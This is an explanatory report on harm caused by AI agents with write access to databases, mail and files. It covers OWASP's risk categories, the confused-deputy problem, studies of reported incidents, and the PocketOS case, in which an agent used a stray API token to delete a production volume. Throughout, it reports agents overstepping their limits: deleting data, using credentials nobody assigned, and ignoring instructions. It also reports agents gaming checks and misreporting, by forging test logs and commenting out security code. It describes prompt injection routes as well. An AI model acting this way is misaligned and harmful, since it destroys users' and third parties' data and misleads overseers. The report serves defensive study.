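# Damage done by AI agents with write access to databases, email and files

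## How an agent's tool call turns into damage

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It generates an action, receives the result and repeats until its output marks the task as complete. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software that the model can call to search the web, query a database or send an email. Many tools only read data, but write-capable tools can change, delete or send it, so an error in the model's text can empty a database table, email a private letter to a stranger or overwrite a configuration file.

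Companies give agents such tools because useful work requires them. Someone has to decide what each tool may do, using terms from computer security, many of which are older than language models. An ordinary request illustrates most of these terms.

### One request, from the words to the rows

Suppose an employee of a small software company asks an agent with access to the company's customer database to "remove the test customers". Developers created 40 fake customers to test sign-up and billing, and the employee wants them out of the sales figures.

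Damage can start with an ambiguous request, such as "Remove the test customers." "Remove" might mean delete, archive or hide from a report. "Test customers" might mean invented accounts or real people on a free trial. The request also doesn't specify whether to change the database in the production environment, which is the live system that customers use, or the one in the test environment, which is a copy where developers try out changes. A new colleague would probably ask what was meant, but an agent may act on the most likely interpretation without asking.

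Besides the request itself, the model's input includes standing instructions from the company, the earlier conversation and the results of previous tool calls. When a session becomes too long for the model, the software shortens the record, which is called compaction, and this can drop an instruction such as "never delete anything in production". The input can also contain text written by strangers. To find the test accounts, for example, the agent may read the customer table, including whatever customers typed into the name and notes fields.

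The model then issues a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here it might ask a general query tool to run this:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`

The statement deletes every customer whose email address contains the letters "test", including the invented accounts and everyone at a firm called Contest Media.

A model only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to carry out the call. The harness may block a call or first show an approval prompt, where a person can allow or refuse it. A person who sees the line above without a count of the matching rows has little information to judge it by and may well click "allow". Some people turn the prompts off.

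In many set-ups the harness passes the call to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from 2024. The server's author decides how much each tool can do. One tool might accept a single account number and refuse any account without a "test" flag, while another might run any database statement it receives. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*, a lesson from a security vendor, describes the second pattern as typical, with the agent given a broad capability and nothing in the tool's definition limiting it to the narrow purpose its makers intended. The server may also have defects, such as a setting that points to the wrong database.

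The server logs in to the database with a credential (a password, key or token) that determines what the tool may do there. The database checks the statement against that credential's permissions and, if they allow it, carries out the deletion.

A statement may change more rows than those it specifies. Many databases link tables so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders and invoices. An automatic rule may send each deleted customer a farewell email. Standby copies, which protect the company against a failed disk, repeat the deletion within seconds. After a deletion meant for 40 test customers, the tool returns a message such as "412 rows deleted", and the agent may report only that the test customers are gone.

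### Why the credential sets the limit

The database received a statement and a credential, not the words "remove the test customers". It would have treated them the same way whether they came from a careful administrator or a thief. The wording of the request, the standing instructions and the quality of the model all affect how likely a harmful call is, while the credential determines how much damage the worst call can do.

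A tool's reach is everything it could change with the credential it holds, whether or not the task needs it. If the credential allows an agent to delete from every table, the whole database is within reach, even if the agent has only ever touched three rows.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent gets more access than it needs. People give it tools that do more than its purpose requires, usually because each tool bundles many capabilities together. Agents also inherit "ambient authority", meaning the credentials, network access and execution rights of the environment in which they run. An agent that a developer starts on a laptop may be able to use every key stored there, although nobody decided to grant it that access. An agent can also come across keys while it works, and the paper gives the example of a failed software-deployment tool whose error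 log contains them. An estimate of the most an agent could access should therefore include every credential it could come across, as well as the one in its settings.

The standard safeguard is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists violating this rule as a weakness in its own right, one that "amplifies the consequences of other weaknesses". With an agent, the other weakness may be as minor as a search pattern that matches too much. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare systems, recommends applying the rule by treating an agent with database access as a new user role, with the same access controls and logging as human users.

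Least privilege does not remove the danger when the task requires a dangerous permission. An agent assigned to delete test customers needs a credential that allows deletion, and ordinary database permissions apply to whole tables. Without further rules, a credential that can delete the 40 fake accounts can also delete the real ones in the same table.

### Three routes to harm

A misreading is a harmful action caused by the agent's own error about the goal, the scope, the environment or the tool. The Contest Media deletion, which involved no attack, is an example.

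In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In the running example, the attacker could plant them in the notes field of a customer record. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang et al., 2026) traces the problem to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to separate instructions from the content they apply to. Conventional database software can keep a command and its data in separate channels, but a language model receives both as text and has to infer from the text which parts carry authority.

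The remaining route bypasses the model, because a flaw in the tool itself can let outsiders call it directly. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore, gives the example of a tool that fails to verify a caller's identity or permissions before a privileged action. If the company's MCP server accepts calls from anyone on the network, an attacker can delete customer records without prompting the agent. Email has had this problem for decades. Spammers look for open relays, which are servers that pass on mail for anyone, and they can use an email tool that never checks its caller in the same way.

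Khoo and colleagues use nearly the same division: agent failure, external manipulation, and tool or resource malfunction. Their last heading is wider because it includes tools that an attacker has tampered with. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example of such tampering: a shopping agent places a proper order, but the corrupted tool sends it to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses only two headings in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): attacks on agents and accidental harm from their actions.

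The finer division is useful because a remedy for one route does not carry over to the others. Filtering out planted instructions does not stop an agent from misreading a request, and wording the request more precisely does not secure an open server. Limiting what a credential can access, however, limits the damage on every route.

Injection and the open server share a structure that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident on a shared computer. A compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory, where it stored usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for its debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Every permission check had worked correctly. The compiler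 was acting with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to specify which one a particular write relied on. Hardy preferred to attach the permission to the request, so that a user who names a file must also hand over the right to write to it.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting for them. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), applies the idea to agents with the example of an attacker who cannot run high-privilege database queries and tricks an agent that can into running them. OWASP advises narrowing the agent's permissions and checking that the person who submits a prompt is allowed to perform the action. That check works against a dishonest user, but it does much less against instructions an attacker has put in a customer record, because the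 person who submitted the prompt is an employee authorized to perform the action.

### OWASP's category for tool misuse

Security teams increasingly classify these events using the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main risks that OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 contributors. The second entry, ASI02, is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-lead, gives the definition from the release candidate: "Agents misuse legitimate tools using prompt manipulation or privilege control". The listed results are data theft, unsafe operations, manipulated output and hijacked workflows.

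The neighbouring entries are Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), in which someone steers the agent towards another party's objectives, and Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), in which, as Sotiropoulos puts it, "an agent inherits more authority than it should have". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 public records by working rules that make the entries easier to tell apart.

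| Entry | What the record must show, by the rules of Kumar and colleagues | The customer request gone wrong in that way |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Attacker-supplied content redirects the agent's objective, decisions or actions | A planted note turns the clean-up into an export of the customer list |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its granted privileges | A loose search pattern deletes real customers |
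| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegation, identity or inherited privileges | The agent deletes with an administrator's password left over from another task |

The rule for ASI02 doesn't mention an attacker, so honest mistakes count. Microsoft, whose staff helped review the list, likewise includes "ambiguous instructions" among the causes in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and Snyk adds flawed planning. This is a change from OWASP's own threat guide, in which the Tool Misuse entry covers only manipulation by attackers and a separate entry covers agents that misinterpret their goals. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) still takes a narrower view, proposing an audit rule that counts an event as ASI02 only if untrusted content or abnormal feedback influenced the call. The Contest Media deletion would probably not qualify under that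 rule.

There is a practical argument for the broad reading. Microsoft notes that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Narrow permissions and a way to undo deletions help limit the damage from a delete tool whatever triggered it, and people can plan for both before anyone has established a cause.

The label "tool misuse" in an incident report also doesn't show whether anyone attacked, which is the first thing an investigator needs to know. The category overlaps with others, since a hijacked agent usually does its harm by misusing a tool. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes to the 451 records that fell within the list's scope, and 350 records have more than one, though some of that overlap comes from rules that append codes to earlier labels. Even the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario,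 2025) places similar harm under different codes. It cites a case involving Amazon's assistant Q under ASI02, but a coding agent's deletion of a database at Replit under ASI10, "Rogue Agents". The route and the tool's reach are more useful than the code for deciding what access to give an agent.

### Four questions to ask of any tool

The credential's permissions and the server's code determine what a tool call can reach, and the tool's name is a poor guide to either. Published incident reports rarely include this information. In the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, the field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records, so anyone judging an agent has to inspect the system it runs on.

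The damage depends partly on whether anyone can undo the effect. A deleted row may be recoverable if a backup exists and the credential used to delete the row could not also delete the backup. A sent email cannot be unsent. Some effects are only partly reversible. For example, the company can restore the 372 real customers, but it cannot withdraw the farewell messages they have already read.

Damage can go unnoticed at first. The agent's own report is weak evidence, since an agent that has misread its task may still report success, and the logs can look normal too. Snyk describes a fictional support agent that can look up any customer and draft emails. In response to a ticket worded like an internal procedure, the agent puts sensitive account details in its reply, and a human reviewer skims the draft and approves it. The agent repeats this on similar tickets for an hour. No alarm goes off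 because every credential is valid and every call is within policy, and the company learns of the leak when a customer reports receiving someone else's data. Delay can also make a recoverable deletion permanent, as when a company keeps backups for seven days and notices the missing customer records on the tenth.

The employee who typed the request loses an afternoon, but the customers at Contest Media lose their accounts, even though they neither chose the agent nor saw the approval prompt. An agent with an email tool may harm a stranger who has no connection to the company. The person who grants access can accept a risk to their own files, but has much weaker grounds for accepting one on behalf of people who will never hear of the decision.

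## What reported incidents show about damage and its causes

No public source shows how often agents with write access do damage, because nobody publishes how many sessions end without trouble. There are many public complaints, security disclosures and post-mortems, and in 2026 two research groups systematically reviewed some of them. Both groups studied coding agents, which write and repair software, often on a developer's own machine. Their findings therefore apply most directly to files, and only by analogy to mailboxes or customer databases.

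### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, where users publicly report faults in a program. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, with Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61) well ahead of the rest. The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

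The study sorts the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack), and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). Its impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each figure leaves out reports with too little detail to classify. For example, the 40% given for unrecoverable losses is a share of only the reports that mention whether the files were recovered.

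Overwriting is the most common kind of harm (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In the overwriting cases, agents replaced source code with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes or replaced real data with generated data. The file keeps its name and location, so the loss is easier to miss than a deletion. Removing a tool's permission to delete but not its permission to write therefore addresses the smaller part of this damage.

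In 42% of the reports, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as stored keys (13%). One agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the entire toolchain, the programs that turn source code into working software. An agent started in a project folder usually runs with all of the user's privileges, so it can also access files outside that folder.

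Of the losses, 31% were easy to reverse, for example through version control, and 29% took substantial effort. The other 40% could not be fully recovered, with 17% partly lost and 23% lost entirely. In one of the worse cases, Cowork, an Anthropic product, destroyed 110 legal documents that a user kept in an iCloud folder. iCloud can leave an empty placeholder on a computer while the document itself stays online. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

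In reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%, such as invented test results or made-up recovery steps. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, 10% found out later and 8% never did. These figures can undercount unnoticed harm, because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. Security researchers reported the cases that victims never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials.

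### How the model contributed

Zhong and colleagues found that the model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. One report can count under all three. The harness and user totals concern filters, sandboxes and approval prompts, which a later section covers. The study distinguishes six model-related causes, which also overlap.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
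| Wrong goal | 76 | During a folder clean-up, an agent deleted years of teaching materials instead of archiving the files it could not categorise |
| Wrong scope | 50 | A user asked for the removal of only those files the agent had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | An agent tried to delete a file named "~", a character that also stands for the home folder on the command line, and deleted the home folder |
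| Instructions ignored | 38 | An agent threw away three days of saved work with a command that the project's rules file prohibited |
| Instructions lost in compaction | 28 | After compaction, an agent rewrote a project's version history without permission, despite earlier instructions restricting such changes |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Text planted in a web page led an agent to send stored credentials to an attacker |

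The first three causes are all forms of misreading and together account for 130 reports. Some incidents fit more than one cause. The Contest Media deletion could count as wrong scope, because it included more accounts than the user meant, or as incorrect tool use, because the search pattern was bad. "Wrong goal" also includes milder behaviour than the example in the table, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes, so not all 76 reports in that category involve deletions.

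Ignored instructions and lost instructions need different fixes. The agent that discarded work explained that it gets absorbed in the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules". A better model might do that less often. After compaction, though, the instruction may no longer be in the model's input, and Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot fix that. If someone protects a folder by telling the agent to leave it alone, that protection may disappear partway through a long session. When an agent uses a tool incorrectly, it may still have understood the task, and a tool that accepts one named file instead of a free-form command would remove much of the opportunity for error.

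The cause counts, 218 against 168, cover all 290 reports, including 83 in which no effect was shown, so they don't establish that the harness is more often to blame when files disappear. The published list includes a request for warning labels on destructive commands and a complaint that a harness kept asking for permission after the user had told it to stop. Reports like these are informative about harnesses but describe no lost data.

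### 547 failures in GitHub issues

The other study is larger and covers more kinds of failure. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for failures of "operational safety", meaning unintended harm during ordinary use, without an attacker. They started with 16,586 issues from the GitHub repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three open-weight language models voted on each issue, which cut the pool to 789. The first author and two annotators reviewed those and removed set-up errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, leaving 547 confirmed failures.

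The two annotators trained together on 100 issues and then labelled test sets of 30 and 39 issues on their own. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Trained colleagues can therefore apply the first author's categories consistently, though someone with a different view of the field might have drawn the categories differently.

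The researchers also graded each failure for severity:

- 5 (critical): immediate and irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code.
- 4 (high): severe harm that people can repair with a lot of manual work.
- 3 (medium): silent degradation, for example a security check that the agent commented out to get past a failing test.
- 2 (low): problems that make the code harder to maintain.
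- 1 (negligible): matters of style.

Of the failures, 150 were rated level 5 and 176 level 4, together almost 60% of the total. The most common type was the constraint violation, where an agent broke an explicit instruction (221 issues). Destructive operations came next (134), followed by authorization bypasses, where an agent got past an access rule or acted without the approval it needed (100). An issue can have more than one of these labels. Issues are also labeled by consequence, with 170 leading to data loss, 101 to security breaches and 48 to financial loss.

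Misleading reports from the agent were also common. The study found 86 issues in which the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, 53 in which it forged evidence, such as a fake test log, and 50 in which it presented flawed or unverified work with great confidence. Al Hasan and Biswas call the unsupported claims "deception" but say the word describes the output, not the model's intent.

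Some of the damage was financial and involved no deletion. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft Azure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data, the price tiers or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and didn't warn the developer about the cost. Six months later the developer found a bill of $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30.

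The developer lost no records in this case, and a backup would not have helped. The agent's credential let it create paid services, and so spend the developer's money. A reviewer who checks only what a tool can delete would miss this risk. A spending cap or a price alert would have been the relevant safeguard. The task had also apparently succeeded, which may explain why nobody looked for six months.

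### Tasks and contributing factors

More than 65% of the 547 failures occurred while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. Bug fixing led to 125 constraint violations and 77 destructive operations, while setup and configuration led to 90 violations and 65 destructive operations. Documentation work accounted for 46 failures and optimisation for 18.

Risk may well grow with write access, as Al Hasan and Biswas infer from these counts, but the counts can't establish it. In their discussion of validity, they themselves warn against using the counts to compare the risk of tasks. Bug fixing could lead the list simply because people mostly use coding agents for it. The severity grades are a slightly better guide, since they compare reported failures with each other. High or critical failures made up 65.1% of those in bug fixing and 68.4% of those in setup, but less than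 half of those in documentation and optimisation. That gap is real, but much smaller than the contrast between catastrophic and safe tasks that the paper's wording suggests. Documentation is also a poor stand-in for read-only work, because writing it changes files.

The study also lists the factors that contributed to each failure, and again an issue can have several. In 244 issues, the agent put its main task ahead of an explicit instruction. In one of these, it rewrote a data layer after the user had told it to keep the existing structure. In 141 issues, the agent treated a sensitive item like any other. When one user asked for help with an authorization error, the agent searched the machine for credentials, found some, and used them in a request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs.

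In 136 issues, the agent had a mistaken view of the system. One agent relied on notes that were eight days out of date, concluded that a working login was broken and proposed to delete and rebuild it. Two closely related factors were wrongly configured tools or interfaces (134 issues), where the agent relied on general knowledge without checking the system in front of it, and failure to retrieve the current state of the project (105 issues). In 122 issues, the agent hid a problem without fixing it, for instance by commenting out the code that raised an error. The rarest factor was an overactive safety rule (15 issues). In one case, the agent deleted a list of offensive words that a developer had written for a moderation filter, even though the developer had chosen "no".

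These descriptions are useful as records of visible patterns, but much weaker as explanations of what happened inside the model. Issue reports rarely include a full record of the session, and some of the evidence is the agent's own admission of fault, which is generated text and no more reliable than its earlier claim to have fixed the bug. The researchers examined just 15 issues to separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the software around it. They attributed nine to the model and six to the software, and they call the result preliminary.

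Even so, these factors suggest what to check in a tool. If agents often act on outdated information about the system, it matters whether the tool shows the current state before it changes anything. If they often set aside a prohibition to complete the task, the credential's permissions or the tool's code should enforce that prohibition, so that it holds whatever the model prioritises.

### What the counts can bear

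None of these figures is a probability of failure. Calculating one would require the total number of sessions, which isn't public. Kumar and colleagues give a similar caution about their registry of 487 records, discussed earlier, because the counts depend on who publishes and reports seldom mention controls that worked. They also measured how much the mix of sources affects the results. Among 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved harm to a real party. That share rose to 31% when they excluded a single research website and to 40% when they excluded the ten largest sources.

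Reporting bias skews the counts in more than one direction. People are more likely to write up the deletion of a home folder than the loss of a file they restored in a minute, which inflates the shares of severe and permanent harm. Damage that nobody notices goes unreported. Companies often deal with incidents internally, so public GitHub issues probably under-represent these incidents. The counts also can't be used to rank products. Claude Code appears often in both collections, and Al Hasan and Biswas attribute its frequency in theirs to its popularity and busy issue tracker.

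The two studies are also not fully independent. Both rely on GitHub issues from overlapping months, many of them about the same product, so some events may appear in both. They still disagree on similar measures. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent didn't follow instructions in 19% of their reports, while constraint violations make up 40% of the GitHub failures in the other study. The gap probably comes from what each group collected and how it defined its labels, and neither figure measures how often agents disobey instructions in ordinary use.

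Language models did part of the sorting in both studies. In the file study, the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, an agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own. In the GitHub study, the models' vote discarded about 95% of the issues before the manual review. The researchers preferred missing some genuine failures to including false ones, so poorly documented incidents are likely to be missing.

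A report can also be wrong. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to collect 253 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and check each against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, usually in a number, a date or a model's name. Another two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

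The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In the GitHub study, failures in which an agent lost track of earlier constraints or the state of the project peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to five in January 2026. This may be because newer models can handle longer sessions, but the researchers couldn't confirm it. For rating a tool at the end of 2026, both studies are more useful as lists of reported failures to check against what the tool can access than as estimates of how likely those failures are.

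### Misreading and injection in the record

In the file study, 130 reports involve misreading and 21 involve prompt injection. The GitHub study can't add to this comparison because it was designed to study harm without an attacker. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who separated harm in real use from attacks that researchers had demonstrated.

Of the 199 incidents that met the criteria, 72 had harmed someone in real use. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72, and only two of the 72 were prompt injection. By contrast, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. Data loss was the most common harm in real use (32 of 72). The leading causes were a wrong target, such as the wrong environment or path (23), and unchecked authority (21), where the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human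 process would require. Language models assigned these labels too. The model that had settled disputed labels in the first round later relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier results, and it agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66 of them. This check wasn't fully independent, but six disagreements are too few to reverse a split of 62 to 10.

Prompt injection appears mostly in researchers' demonstrations, while misreading mostly affects actual users. This record is consistent with injection being rare in practice, which would mean that people granting access should worry chiefly about mistakes, but it is also consistent with a fair number of injections going unnoticed. Users are likely to notice a missing database, but they may not notice that someone has copied a key, because the original is still there. Successful disclosure also keeps incidents out of the record,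 because the vendor fixes the flaw before it causes harm. In the registry of Kumar and colleagues, only two of 199 responsible disclosures and three of 86 research demonstrations involved harm to a real party.

That registry also complicates the broader claim that accidents outnumber attacks. Among its 336 records of generative systems that acted, 44 cases of real harm came from attacks in the wild and 34 from failures with no adversary. The two catalogues count attacks differently. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by a malicious owner and put attack campaigns described in threat reports in a separate group, while the registry puts every attack or attempt observed in the wild under one heading. The registry's creators declare a conflict of interest because they work for a company that sells agent-security products. The narrower finding, that reports of harm from misreading far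 outnumber reports of harm from prompt injection, is better supported than any claim about attackers in general.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera, reports 344 verified cases, 188 of them without an outside attacker. The cases were drawn from 7,246 public records, sorted by a language model and then by hand. The figure of 188 comes from a vendor and is imprecise. The article describes these cases both as direct harm without an attacker and as incidents involving corporate production environments, which may not be the same, and its three categories add up to 218. Some of the cases involve robotaxis. The largest subgroup is deletion and destroyed code, with 65 incidents. This agrees with the other studies, but the underlying reports overlap with theirs and so provide little independent evidence.

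Planted instructions exist outside research. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured hidden text addressed to AI systems on GitHub and cites earlier work that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. On GitHub, however, a dominant use of such text was by people directing their own agents. The number of hidden instructions is therefore weak evidence of how many are hostile, and even weaker evidence of how many succeed.

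Experiments can test what happens when a suspected cause is removed, which catalogues of incidents cannot do. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of their incidents offline, usually in two versions that differed only in the suspected cause, and ran five models from four vendors on them. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the cause present and in at most 1% without it. Each model did harm more often in rebuilds without an attacker (20% to 31% of sessions) than in rebuilds of prompt injection incidents (0% to 28%). A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same rebuilds.

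These rates are for sessions that contain a trap, and ordinary work contains fewer traps. The injection result also somewhat understates the models' vulnerability, because the rebuilds follow published attacks and a real attacker can try something new. The highest rates came from tampered tools and packages, where the models did harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, so a model that is good at ignoring malicious text may still rely on a tampered tool.

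The share of incidents that involve prompt injection also depends on what an agent reads. Prompt injection accounts for 27 of the 67 coding incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued, but for 36 of the 49 that involved enterprise agents, browser agents or personal assistants. Most of those 36 are researchers' demonstrations, so they show that such attacks are possible, not how often they happen. Still, a coding agent works mostly on material its user chose, while an agent with a mailbox reads whatever strangers send, so the scarcity of prompt injection in incidents that damaged source files is weak evidence that mailboxes are safe.

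## Giving an agent database credentials

The leading cause of real harm in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment. Anyone who lets an agent write to a database makes five choices that affect this risk, sometimes without noticing: which environment the agent can reach, what its credential permits, which other keys it could find, whether a deletion needs a second step, and whether the same credential can destroy the backups. At PocketOS, a small software company, all five went wrong in a single request in April 2026.

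### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company, and used the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in the test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.

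The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk where Railway keeps a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token for Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request to delete the volume, which held the production database, and nine seconds later the database and the volume's backups were gone.

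Neither Crane nor Railway explains how a job in the test environment ended with a request naming a production volume. The agent later wrote that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, which doesn't establish whether they did.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April. In a post published on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database also gives 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, implies the 25th instead, because it describes Sunday 26 April as the day after the incident.

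The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, car rental businesses no longer had any record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe continued to bill them.

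Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. The outage lasted much longer, since Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible more than 30 hours after the deletion.

Crane wrote his post during the outage, after contacting lawyers, so it isn't a neutral account. But Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab disputes what happened to the backups. He says the agent's call only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Either way, PocketOS could not restore recent data without Railway's help.

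### The environment and the token's permissions

PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment, but the token it used also worked in production. Two environments are separate for an agent only if no credential it can obtain works in both. Moving production to a different Railway account would have blocked this call if the token belonged to the test account. But PocketOS used the token to manage its services' web domains, so it may well have belonged to the production account anyway, and a separate test environment alone would probably not have saved the database.

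Narrower token permissions could have prevented the damage, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether they were available. Crane writes that Railway doesn't let users limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover an entire account, a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token covered an entire account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

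Crane appears to be wrong that Railway's tokens can't be limited by environment, but largely right that they can't be limited by operation. The three settings limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab describes none that would allow changes to domains but block deletion of volumes. Railway also supports OAuth, a standard for granting an app specific permissions, but designed that option for third-party apps. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the loss, but one for the production project might not have, because managing production domains requires access to production.

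Limiting which operations the token could perform would have protected the database, whichever environment the token belonged to. Some hosting companies offer such limits. *Delete a volume*, Akamai's documentation for a similar command, lists a specific permission for reading and writing volumes. Deleting a volume there is also immediate and irreversible, but a token for managing domains wouldn't need that permission.

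### Keys within the agent's view

Nobody gave the agent the token, but it was already available to programs running on the user's machine. Such keys are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 88% required a credential, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The paper also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

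*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's own credential fails as it tries to submit code, while another person's credential is within reach. The scoring rules allow the agent to discover that credential but count any attempt to use it as a violation, even a failed one, unless the user authorised it. The principle is that "A credential is an identity, not a key." By this standard, PocketOS's agent went wrong when it took a token that nobody had assigned to its task, before it deleted anything.

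The behaviour was foreseeable. Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in the system card for Opus 4.6, a safety report it published with the model in February 2026, though not enough to affect its decision to release the model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* says the card also warned of risky actions taken without permission during coding. In one test, according to The American Bazaar, the model found a token for the chat service Slack in its environment and used it to interact with systems that were off limits.

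The call would have failed if the token had not been in that file. But removing keys works as a general safeguard only if people find every key before the agent does. Making keys expire relies less on finding them all. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the security of AI-assisted programming, recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and get a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. A domain token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. The survey also recommends basing permissions on the task, so that an agent repairing a failing test doesn't get write access to the system that releases the software.

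### A second step, and backups out of reach

Railway already gave owners 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its dashboard, but not through its API. This difference was documented. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had told another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

After the PocketOS loss, Railway (2026) extended the delay to the API. If it had done so a week earlier, Crane, who contacted the company within ten minutes, could have cancelled the deletion. Of the five barriers, the delay is the one that would most clearly have saved the data by itself, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. But it might not have prevented an interruption, and it works only if someone notices the deletion in time. Anyone relying on such a delay should check whether the credential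 that started the deletion can also end the delay early.

A delayed deletion can confuse the person or program that requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw that deleted volumes were still listed, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent checking its own work could do the same. Railway emails the owner a restoration link when it queues a deletion, so a person also learns of it.

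Crane's preferred remedy is a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't meet that standard, because an agent can type the name. A message to the owner's phone would meet it, provided the agent has no access to those messages.

Crane points to a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A nightly copy kept off the developer's machine under a different credential would have reduced the loss from three months of data to about a day, though it wouldn't have stopped the deletion. Railway's offsite copies eventually limited the loss, but PocketOS couldn't restore them itself and spent the weekend not knowing whether anyone could.

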